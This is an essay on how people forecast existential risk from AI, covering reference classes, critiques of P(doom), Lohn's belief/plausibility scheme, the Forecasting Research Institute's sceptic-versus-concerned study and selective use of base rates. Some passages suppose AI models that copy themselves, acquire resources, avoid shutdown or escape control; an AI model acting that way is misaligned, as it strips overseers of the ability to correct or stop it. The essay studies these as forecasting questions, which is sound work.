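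Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one may get luckier events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation with the first scoring rule, the test would then need about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1 percent. Organisers could conceivably run such a test on rare events like factory explosions. It still wouldn't show who is right about AI, because a forecaster may exaggerate the danger from AI but not from factories.

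The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is political. They think a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly owes those companies an explanation, which it cannot give by citing a number that nobody can explain. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting catastrophe as research, or AI's economic effects for policy. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

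A reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high, since uncertainty means the risk could be higher than estimated as well as lower. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is also a forecast without a reference class. They discuss why risk estimates may be too high but not why they may be too low, arguing that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to justify the estimate. This is a reasonable rule about the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

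Another reader pointed out that we can state the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. This is a problem for combined estimates too. Freitas-Groff's asteroid rate assumes that nobody intervenes, while the rates for cars and medicines come from closely regulated industries, so it is unclear how much safety work a weighted average of them assumes.

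### In defence of writing a number down

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions, only vaguer ones. They call a risk "negligible" or an outcome very unlikely, and listeners interpret such words very differently. Someone who says restrictions would increase the risk should be able to say by how much.

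Hickman also argued that changes in a forecast are informative. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent on 15 December 2021, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February. Some commentators were still writing during this period that Russia would not invade, but it did on 24 February. The example shows that people can forecast a rare event usefully without an obvious reference class. But troops were gathering at the border, and the forecasters learned within weeks whether they were right. An estimate of AI risk could rise from 5 to 10 percent without anyone ever learning whether the change was justified.

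Hickman's other example supports using numbers, perhaps more than she intended. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1 percent. After such an attack, this person would raise the existential risk to one in a thousand. Hickman calls that a tenfold increase, but it is a thousandfold. The figures also contradict each other. A 1 percent chance of the attack times a one in a thousand risk afterward gives a risk of one in 100,000 from that scenario alone, which is ten times the total risk the person started with. Nobody could have noticed this contradiction if the person had only said "negligible" and "more worried".

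Precision has this benefit, but it does not make a statement accurate. Hickman thinks the exact distribution of forecasts matters less to policymakers than the scenarios and warning signs that forecasters identify while making them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of that, since they object to governments acting on the numerical estimate.

### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a compromise. Andrew Lohn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and he thinks a single probability hides how much of it rests on evidence. He would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). He then defines:

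- Belief = *C*, the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe.
- Plausibility = *C* + *I*, whatever the evidence against it has not ruled out.
- Probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out.

He illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

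Experts who give the same probability can therefore differ greatly in how much they think is known. Someone with *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and no ignorance puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent. So does someone with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996, who thinks almost nothing is known.

A weighted average of reference classes can't represent ignorance, because the weights must add up to 1. Lohn's method for experts of limited reliability can. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks the classes are only 30 percent reliable as a guide to AI. A combined estimate of 5.7 percent then becomes a belief of 1.7 percent and a plausibility of 72 percent. An estimate of 1.1 percent becomes a belief of 0.3 percent and a plausibility of 70 percent. The two sets of weights behind these estimates now give similar results, because 70 percent of each result is assigned to ignorance.

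Combining several people's answers is less straightforward. Lohn takes two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe and shows how the result changes with the meaning of the remaining 85 and 80 percent:

| What the rest of each expert's confidence means | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32 percent | 100 percent |
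| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4 percent | 4 percent |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3 percent | 32 percent |
| The same, but each expert is only 30 percent reliable | Dempster's | 8 percent | 58 percent |
| The same, but each expert is only 30 percent reliable | Yager's | 8 percent | 59 percent |

The two rules differ in how they treat contradictions. In the second and third rows, the experts contradict each other with a weight of 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.29. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales what is left, giving 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4 percent. Yager's rule keeps the 0.03 and counts the 0.29 as ignorance. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a method closer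 to averaging.

Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable". His proposal also doesn't settle what a government should do. He suggests that a high plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor take the same ignorance as a reason not to impose restrictions. But the proposal does require experts to say whether a low estimate reflects evidence of safety or only a lack of evidence of danger.

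### What is left to argue about

Two people can use the weighted average to find out where they differ, even if they don't agree on an estimate. In the three-class example, one person gets 1.1 percent and the other 5.7 percent, almost entirely because the first puts 10 percent of the weight on displaced species and the second puts 80 percent. They can then discuss whether advanced AI would behave like a rival species instead of arguing about asteroids.

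They may also be able to limit how far apart their estimates are. If both accept the three arithmetic means and give every class at least 10 percent of the weight, both estimates must fall between 1.1 and 5.7 percent. With the geometric mean for species, the limits would be about 0.5 and 3.2 percent. These limits depend on which classes are listed, and the true risk could lie outside them, as it does for the smoker who worked with asbestos.

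Anyone whose final estimate falls outside the agreed range needs evidence about AI itself, and the further outside it falls, the stronger that evidence must be. A pessimist who moves from 5.7 percent to 50 percent needs evidence that is about 16 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. An optimist who moves from 1.1 percent to 0.01 percent needs evidence that is about 108 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is.

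## Whether outside-view reasoners are a genuine type

Two people can agree on a list of reference classes and still disagree about how far to trust any of them. One explanation is that they are different kinds of thinker, one trusting base rates and the other trusting explicit arguments about how AI will behave. If so, we should be able to predict people's views of AI risk from which kind they are. Those who trust base rates would mostly be optimists, because no technology has ever ended civilisation, and those who trust explicit arguments would mostly be pessimists.

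Aryeh Englander's *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* (2024) describes two versions of this divide. Englander had been studying disagreements about AI risk for a PhD. He uses "meta-crux" to mean a disagreement about how to reason or decide, rather than about AI itself. In the first version, worried people argue step by step that AI is dangerous, and unworried people reply that they will pay attention once they see empirical evidence or a proven theorem. Englander associates the worried side with philosophers and the unworried side with engineers and practising scientists, but allows for many exceptions.

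The second version divides people who do take abstract arguments seriously. Some give more weight to broad economic models and broad reference classes, and others to detailed mechanisms or to narrow trends that conflict with the broader ones. Englander is fairly confident that these clusters are "real and distinct enough to be significant" but does not know how to define them precisely. The post is based on impressions from years of reading, and Englander says it has no rigorous method behind it.

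### What a type would require

People obviously differ in how often they mention precedent when they argue about AI. To show that they belong to different types, we would need more than that:

1. **The habit shows across topics.** Someone who starts from base rates when forecasting AI should also do so when forecasting wars, house prices and their own deadlines.
2. **We can measure the habit without knowing the person's conclusion.** If we call people outside-view reasoners because they think AI is safe, we learn nothing from finding that outside-view reasoners think AI is safe.
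3. **The habit limits which reference class the person picks.** Otherwise it cannot predict their view of AI risk.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Freitas-Groff's average extinction rates differed more than a thousandfold between reference classes, so of two people who always start with a base rate, one could start with the highest and the other with the lowest.

Researchers can probably meet the second condition, because the software that Karvetski and colleagues trained measures how a person reasons, whatever they conclude. Their data are also relevant to the first condition, since each forecaster answered questions on several subjects. But few of those questions concerned technology, so a forecaster's score is weak evidence of whether they would look for a base rate when the subject is AI.

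### One name for many practices

To measure the habit in arguments about AI, we would also have to decide what counts as an outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, once urged people to use it far more. Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) takes that back and recommends dropping the term, because people now use it for too many things. Kokotajlo compiled a list of them from what he calls fuzzy memories of hundreds of conversations. Besides reference class forecasting, people said "outside view" when they:

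- extended a trend;
- averaged several methods, choosing the weights by feel;
- adjusted an estimate to correct for a bias they suspected;
- deferred to a survey, a market or conventional wisdom;
- doubted a claim because it sounded like science fiction;
- had a low prior, even if it came from raw intuition.

He made a second list for "inside view", and some entries on the two lists are hard to tell apart:

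| Called an outside view | Called an inside view |
|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend and arguing that it is the right one to extend |
| Deferring to many people | Deferring to the few people one trusts most |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive | The same model |

Kokotajlo's main complaint is that these practices gain credibility from reference class forecasting, the one that forecasting research supports. Someone whose friends tend to expect advanced AI soon might move their own estimate later to correct for this, and call that taking the outside view. But reference class forecasting corrects a bias by looking up how similar cases turned out. This person decides by feel how far to move the estimate, and does not ask whether other biases push it the opposite way.

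Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20 percent of uses of the term "outside view" involve reference classes. If that is roughly right, we could not find the people who rely on base rates by asking who takes the outside view.

### Replies to Kokotajlo

One commenter replied that most of the list is a single kind of reasoning, in which people judge by statistics or similar cases without deducing the answer or modelling its causes. People who defer to experts assume that experts in the field are usually right, and people who extend a trend assume that long trends rarely stop abruptly. Doubting weird claims works the same way. If a stranger hands you a flyer saying that politicians are hoarding a quantum cure for cancer, you can dismiss it without knowing any physics, because nearly all such claims on flyers are false. The commenter made an exception only for averaging several methods.

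Kokotajlo answered that the evidence from forecasting tournaments does not cover doubts about weird claims. The commenter agreed that tournament forecasters had probably almost never used such doubts, but still thought the tournaments somewhat relevant. Practices with the same form can therefore differ in reliability. Most of us have seen enough foolish flyers to know how they turn out, but nobody has a comparable record of carefully argued warnings about new technologies.

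Others defended the distinction because they find it useful. A reviewer of the post argued that misuse is a poor reason to give up a term, since people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism". The reviewer would only ask people to say more precisely what they mean. Another reviewer kept using "outside view" for looking at patterns and "inside view" for looking at mechanisms, but did not think either was better or had scientific support.

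Both reviewers were classifying arguments, though, and one person can use both kinds. Hanson had already placed the two views on a continuum. The commenter who defended the list, for example, used both kinds of argument. Some people had argued that human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power, because AI had recently become about as intelligent as an insect at the same time as computers became about as powerful as an insect's brain. The commenter distrusted this argument because well-known researchers had made similar comparisons with insects in the 1990s. When someone pointed to a more careful comparison with bees, the commenter accepted that the old cases mattered less as the new work became more rigorous. The commenter also thought that many people had relied too much on an outside view early in the COVID pandemic.

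This person likes reference classes but drops them when the details give a reason to. Yudkowsky was less hopeful about others, predicting that people who gave up the term "outside view" would just say "reference class forecasting" and keep picking the class that gave the answer they wanted. If he is right, their habit fails the third condition completely.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The most detailed evidence about AI comes from an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran it in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results. Rosenberg and Karger also published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* (2025).

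The institute brought together 11 "skeptics" (optimists in the sense used here) and 11 "concerned" participants to forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
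| Who they were | Nine superforecasters and two experts | AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10 percent | 25 percent |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
| Range at the end | 0.0001 to 2 percent | 2.4 to 55 percent |

The two groups debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, and they had to summarise each other's views. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap between them.

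The debate may explain little of the small change in the medians. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. "Hypothesis #4" is that the groups' worldviews differed on more than AI. They report that the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and that a rapid extinction is therefore unlikely, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

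Both of these are base rates, so the sceptics were not the only ones who reasoned from precedent. Several of the concerned argued that AI would change the world too much for base rates to help. But one of them lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared, which is how an outside-view reasoner should respond to a base rate.

The two starting points also don't contradict each other. The sceptics start from how fast things change, while the concerned group starts from what happens once something more capable exists. The institute asked when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never. Yet both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in over 95 percent of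 economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics expected a long delay between that and dominance because some tasks would still need people and robots would take longer to develop.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand-year horizon. The institute asked about several bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of them at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. This looks more like a disagreement about speed than a split between people who use base rates and people who do not.

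Both groups also agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to predict that humans would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to expect humans to survive alongside something smarter.

### Trust in long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues found another difference that may better distinguish types of reasoner. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. This is close to Englander's first divide. Both groups favoured base rates, but they differed on this, and researchers could look for the same difference in debates unrelated to AI.

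One of the candidate questions that participants forecast gives an idea of how much the difference matters. It asked whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by the end of 2030, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought this only 1 percent likely but would then raise their estimate of a catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. A tenfold increase shows that demonstrations do move the sceptics. Even so, they would still be far below the concerned group, so their distrust of theory can explain only part of the gap. (The demonstration would show what AI can do, and the sceptics also doubted that it would want to harm people.)

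It is also harder than it seems to say who relies on long chains. A concerned participant, called Teshi in the study, pointed out that sceptics tend to multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. Teshi called these "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. If someone names five conditions and gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 3 percent. The risk of extinction is then about 3 percent if these are the conditions for extinction, and about 97 percent if they are the conditions for survival.

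Both groups were therefore willing to forecast by multiplying probabilities. They disagreed about which outcome needs a special explanation, and a general attitude to long arguments does not settle that question.

The sceptics' distrust also rests partly on a base rate. One concerned participant, summarising their case, said that long arguments built on vague concepts like "intelligence" are often wrong "as a reference class". A sceptic gave Y2K as an example of people working through scenarios for disasters that never happened. The worry is sensible, but as with other reference classes in the debate, people don't agree on what belongs in this one, and Y2K is a disputed example.

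### A habit or a side effect

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group may have used long arguments because of what they were predicting, not because they generally prefer such arguments. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas someone who predicts more of the same can point to the record. On this view, the concerned group might be content with base rates when forecasting an election.

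Another reader asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on most questions or only on AI. If only on AI, this may be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. The same reader distrusted long arguments about the future, but was moved by the simple thought that a new class of agents more powerful than us might end up in charge. The reader called this a kind of base rate argument, drawn from colonialism and empire, though a weak one because people get to design the new agents.

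The institute lists as open questions whether the difference would persist in other debates and whether it is related to training, personality or accuracy. It noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, so they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would be more open to new experiences. Either trait would help to explain a stable type, but these are impressions based on 22 people.

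Forecasts on other topics provide a little evidence. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, experts gave higher chances than superforecasters did to every potential source of extinction, including nuclear weapons and biological risks. A general difference between the groups would produce this pattern, but it would not fully explain why the gap was much wider for AI. The forecasts also record only people's conclusions, and the experts might have been more worried for reasons unrelated to how they reason.

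### Whom each group trusts

The groups also differed in whose opinions they took seriously. The institute calculated how much each participant would expect to learn from the answer to a question, as a percentage of what they would learn from being told whether the catastrophe happens.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Have superforecasters become concerned about AI risk? | 1.15 percent | 0.43 percent |
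| Have at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk? | 0 percent | 2.43 percent |

For the median sceptic, no question about the years to 2030 was more informative than the one about superforecasters. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said they would not change their forecasts at all if those researchers became much less worried. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

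Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expected people whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for a good reason, so following those people would not be simple copying. That is a reasonable way to use other people's judgement, but someone could become a sceptic or a pessimist by trusting a particular group, without a settled view of base rates. Englander lists how far to defer to others as a separate meta-crux, and differences in deference could explain some of what looks like a difference in reasoning style.

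### Recruited by conclusion

The collaboration cannot show whether people's reasoning style leads to their conclusions, because the institute chose participants by their conclusions. The sceptics had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. The institute expected the concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The study would look the same whether liking base rates leads people to think AI is safe or people who already think AI is safe come to like base rates because they support that view.

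Leaving out everyone in the middle can also make a weak link look strong. Imagine 100 people who distrust long arguments and 100 who trust them (all the figures are invented):

| Estimate of the risk | People who distrust long arguments | People who trust them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 percent | 30 | 20 |
| 1 to 10 percent | 60 | 60 |
| Above 10 percent | 10 | 20 |

Most people of either reasoning style are in the middle row, and knowing someone's style would help very little in guessing their estimate. A study that recruited only from the top and bottom rows would seem to show a clear divide, because it would find that 60 percent of the sceptics distrust long arguments, compared with only 33 percent of the concerned.

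The two groups also differed in occupation. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who habitually look for comparison classes. The concerned group were mostly people who work on AI risk, and the institute chose them partly because others had recommended them as able to explain concerned views clearly. Given these backgrounds, it is unsurprising that the sceptics cited general lessons about forecasting and the concerned group cited detailed arguments. We don't know how superforecasters who worry about AI, or safety researchers who don't, would have argued.

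Readers of the summary also disagreed about what the sceptics' firmness shows. One thought it a bad sign for an argument if careful forecasters study it for weeks without changing their minds. Others replied that the institute had picked these forecasters for their scepticism, that they had earned their records mostly on political questions settled within months, and that several of the concerned forecasters had records at least as good. The first reader answered that a less selected group of superforecasters had hardly changed their views in 2022 either. That is some evidence that the arguments don't persuade superforecasters, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a style of reasoning or a flaw in the arguments.

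A better study would recruit people by how they reason about topics unrelated to AI. It could use Karvetski and colleagues' method to score their explanations for forecasts about elections and epidemics, and only then ask about AI and record which reference class each person chose. This would test all three conditions for a type.

### Jobs and extinction on one podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) compares how guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast argue about two AI risks. The current version covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models broke each guest's remarks about AI into premises and conclusions, and a third combined the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

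The models then paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and looked for the "root" disagreements, which produce the others. To judge whether a kind of premise causes a disproportionate amount of disagreement, Truong and colleagues compared its share of the root disagreements with its share of everything the two speakers said.

| What the speakers disagree about | Extinction: share of roots | Extinction: expected share | Jobs: share of roots | Jobs: expected share |
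|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1 percent | 28.6 percent | 37.8 percent | 29.0 percent |
| Forecasts | 25.7 percent | 10.7 percent | 47.8 percent | 18.9 percent |
| Facts | 19.0 percent | 38.6 percent | 7.5 percent | 33.8 percent |
| Values | 11.1 percent | 16.6 percent | 6.7 percent | 15.8 percent |

In both debates, people mostly disagree about what causes what and what will happen. But Truong and colleagues grouped the causal arguments and found that they differed between the two debates. Those about jobs were mainly about whether the past is still a guide. Optimists said that automation has moved people into better work before, or that new jobs have made up for lost ones. Some pessimists answered that AI can do mental work too, so this time the new jobs may not appear.

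On extinction, the speakers argued mainly about whether AI's makers can foresee and control what it does. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists replied that there is no credible way to build one soon, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. Only one of the three sources of disagreement between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concerned precedent, namely whether society's past success with countermeasures applies to a disaster it could not recover from. The other two were how gradually AI will improve and whether good AI systems could contain bad ones.

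These results fit poorly with the idea that optimists are outside-view reasoners. On extinction, the optimists on the podcast mostly argued from mechanisms, as the pessimists did. The pessimists' conclusions rested on only slightly more premises, 5.85 on average against 5.47 for the optimists. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration may have favoured general lessons about forecasting because most of them were forecasters, rather than because they were optimists.

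The podcast is a narrow sample because its guests are mostly prominent people and were talking to a host, not writing forecasts. Truong and colleagues also matched up the two sides' causal arguments by their own judgement, so another team might have described the divide differently. Still, many of the same people have views on both jobs and extinction. The published analysis compares debates, but the transcripts could also be used to check whether a guest who cites history about jobs also cites it about extinction. A guest who cited it only about jobs would fail the first condition for a type.

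## Whether both camps use base rates only when convenient

A podcast guest who cites history to show that AI won't destroy jobs, then calls history useless for predicting extinction, may be using it only when it suits them, or may have noticed a real difference between the two questions. Optimists and pessimists often don't check for such a difference before accusing each other of being selective.

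Selective appeal means using a base rate when it favours one's conclusion and rejecting an equally good one when it does not. People can argue endlessly over whether two base rates are equally good, so a workable test has to rely on the person's own standards:

1. Find a base rate that the person accepts and another that they reject.
2. Ask what difference between the two cases justifies this.
3. Imagine that each base rate had pointed to the opposite conclusion, and ask whether the person would still accept that difference as a reason.

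Suppose a mayor opposes a neighbouring city's tram because most trams go over budget, then proposes one at home and says the record doesn't apply. If the mayor's reason is a new forecasting method, we can ask whether the mayor would have accepted it from the neighbour. If not, the mayor is using the base rate selectively. A fixed-price contract with the builder would be a better reason, because the mayor might well have accepted that from the neighbour.

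Someone who fails the test may still be right, and the mayor's tram may still come in on budget. The third step is hypothetical, so the best evidence is often what the person said in an earlier case where the same reasoning went against them.

### Hostile aliens and friendly AIs

A commenter on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* tried a test of this kind on Hanson in 2010. Hanson had criticised people who want to broadcast messages to aliens. In a passage reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Alien Invasion*, he says many of them come from an academic field that assumes aliens are peaceful, on the theory that any other kind soon destroy themselves. He preferred to judge by the closest track record, the discouraging history of contact between cultures, species and ecosystems on Earth.

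The challenger, who appears to be Yudkowsky, asked why a different outside view was not the obvious one. Contacts might have become more peaceful as the parties' technology advanced, in which case extrapolating that trend would give extremely peaceful aliens. He thought Hanson used much the same reasoning to argue that AIs would trade with us, and asked, "Why extrapolate for AIs but not for aliens?" He suspected that people in such cases were making "a selective search for a reference class that supports a foregone conclusion". At best, he said, they had reached the conclusion through an inside view, and at worst through wishful thinking. Either way, calling it an outside view hid the reasoning behind the choice of class.

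Hanson could answer that AIs would develop inside an economy that already has contracts, courts and customers, whereas aliens would arrive as strangers. To apply the third step, we can imagine that strangers had usually met peacefully and that trading partners had usually fought. If Hanson would then expect friendly aliens and hostile AIs, he is not using base rates selectively. He probably would, since he had argued two years earlier that economic ties explain why later growth transitions were less unequal. Wishful thinking is also an unlikely explanation for his view, because he expects the worst from aliens.

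But this defence works only if AIs continue to need the rest of the economy, and Yudkowsky denies that they will. Hanson can pass the test for bias and still be wrong about AI.

The challenger also pointed out that most stars do not seem to have been "eaten", or taken apart for their energy and materials, and said one could as easily infer that any aliens within radio range are environmentalists. Hanson called this weak evidence. Another commenter thought it was strong, and suggested a 99 percent chance that we would see the damage if star-eating aliens were that close. Undamaged stars would then be roughly 100 times as likely if the nearby aliens leave stars alone as if they eat them, so someone who was 90 percent sure that they eat stars should drop to about 8 percent. But aliens that leave stars alone could still be dangerous to us, so even strong evidence that they do so doesn't show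 that contact would go well.

The Foresight Institute commentary compares the debate over broadcasting to Polynesian islanders deciding who may wave at approaching galleons when the sailors can already see the island. If aliens can already detect Earth, Hanson could be right about how contact usually goes, and that would still be no reason to stay silent.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained the outside view as ordinary reasoning that deliberately ignores some evidence to compensate for our flawed judgement. Searching selectively for a reference class defeats that purpose, because the same flawed judgement then picks the class.

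### Four cases

Two well-known optimist positions and two pessimist ones look selective at first sight.

| Who | Base rate they rely on | Record they set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Past panics about technology came to nothing | How much good earlier technologies did |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Earlier technologies took decades to spread | Every proposed reference class for AI extinction |
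| Yudkowsky | Dates for AI derived from biology have failed | Hanson's growth modes and taw's failed prophecies |
| Pessimists who extrapolate trends | AI capabilities have grown steadily | Predictions of doom have failed |

### Andreessen on harms and benefits

Andreessen treats fear of AI as one more technology panic, but in the same essay he says AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created, at least on a par with electricity and microchips and probably beyond them. He thinks it could bring the greatest economic boom of all time. So he treats AI as a typical technology when discussing its dangers but not its benefits.

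One reasonable defense is that the record of past technologies might show whether AI is likely to do more good than harm, while AI's unusual power shows how large the effect will be. If most technologies have done more good than harm, a more powerful one could do far more good. Andreessen also argues that a tool needs only to be capable to be useful, but would need goals of its own to take over, and he thinks AI has none.

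That difference passes the third step for takeover, because someone who believed that AI has no goals could point to it even if earlier technologies had disappointed everyone. But it does not cover misuse, because people who want to do harm have goals, and a more capable tool helps them too. Andreessen accepts that AI will help bad people do bad things, and answers that we already have laws against most of those things and can use AI for defence.

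Andreessen is therefore not simply being selective, but his argument depends on the claim that AI has no goals. A reader who doubts that claim is left with a list of panics about technologies weaker than AI, which Andreessen himself considers more powerful than electricity.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion and extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity and computers to argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Yet they said earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that no reference class can justify a probability of extinction. A pessimist might reasonably ask why they accept historical comparisons when forecasting AI's economic effects but not when estimating the risk of extinction.

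Historians can measure how long past technologies took to spread through the economy, while none of those technologies escaped human control, so there are no outcomes of that kind to count. This difference would hold whichever side it helped. If those technologies had spread in two years instead of forty, historians could still have measured that, and there would still be no record of AI takeovers.

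Narayanan and Kapoor also reject reference classes that favour either side. They dismiss animal extinctions, which would give a high figure, along with the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. But they accept forecasts of AI milestones, because people can check them and build up a track record. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave AI a 96 percent chance of matching humans before 2040, because the question defined this by graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science, but they thought the definition too weak to matter for policy.

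Narayanan and Kapoor are less even-handed about what counts as a qualitative lesson. They say we can draw "qualitative insights" from past breakthroughs and catastrophes, but that we can learn nothing about losing control of a superintelligent AI from comparisons such as animal extinction. If the slow spread of electricity is a useful lesson without a precise number, a pessimist can claim the same for the extinction of the mammoths. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that humans are building AI, whereas mammoths did not build humans. But the comparison with electricity is imperfect too, since electric motors did not write software.

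Their treatment of forecasters raises a similar question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust either group, it should be the superforecasters, because research has found that people trained in forecasting do better than experts in the subject. But that research concerned other subjects, and they argue in the same essay that a good record elsewhere is no evidence of skill at estimating this risk. They don't contradict themselves, because they can say that anyone who does believe such skill carries over should prefer the lower number. A reader could easily miss the "if", though, and conclude that the lower number is supported by evidence.

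They also suggest that forecasters might exaggerate the risk, for example because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. One could as easily suggest that the people who fear AI most refuse to build it, which would make AI researchers as a group too relaxed about the risk. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without data.

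Narayanan and Kapoor look only for exaggeration because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. In a footnote, they come close to applying the third step to this rule. They write that if people ever demanded restrictive policies because of *low* estimates, it would become important to scrutinise possible underestimates just as closely. They commit to a real principle in advance, but they will rarely have to act on it, since hardly anyone calls for restrictions because a risk is small. A harder test would be a government that used a low estimate to justify leaving people exposed to a danger they had not agreed to. In that case, it is not obvious that the burden of evidence should fall only on those who want protection.

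One of their reasons concerns scoring rather than psychology. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so anyone who says an event has no chance of happening gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They infer that a forecaster who is unsure will choose the higher end of their range. However, they concede in another footnote that the score rewards people for reporting the mean of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the risk is 1 percent or one in a million. The mean is about 0.5 percent, which looks high next to one in a million. But if there were many such cases, about 0.5 percent would end in disaster, so the forecaster has not exaggerated. Someone who calls a disaster certain also gets an infinite penalty if it does not happen.

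### Yudkowsky on forecasts from biology

Yudkowsky has long opposed outside views of AI. In the 2005 mailing-list exchange, he wrote that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, and that anyone who tries to put a date on it is "just... plain... screwed". In 2021, though, he published an essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The trick is to estimate how much computation a brain or evolution needed and then work out when computers will have as much. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky's main target was Cotra's more elaborate 2020 model, which pointed to around 2050.

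Yudkowsky's "never works" sounds like a base rate. If he can reject Cotra's model because similar forecasts failed, it seems taw can reject the singularity because similar prophecies failed.

The two classes differ by Yudkowsky's own standard. He accepts an outside view when the past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. Forecasts that convert a brain's computation into a date all use much the same method, while taw's class ranges from the Book of Daniel to machine intelligence. Yudkowsky's essay also gives a causal argument that doesn't depend on the track record of past forecasts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks human-level AI should have arrived when computers first drew 20 watts. He argues that computation is no better a guide to timing, because a brain and an AI may use it in very different ways.

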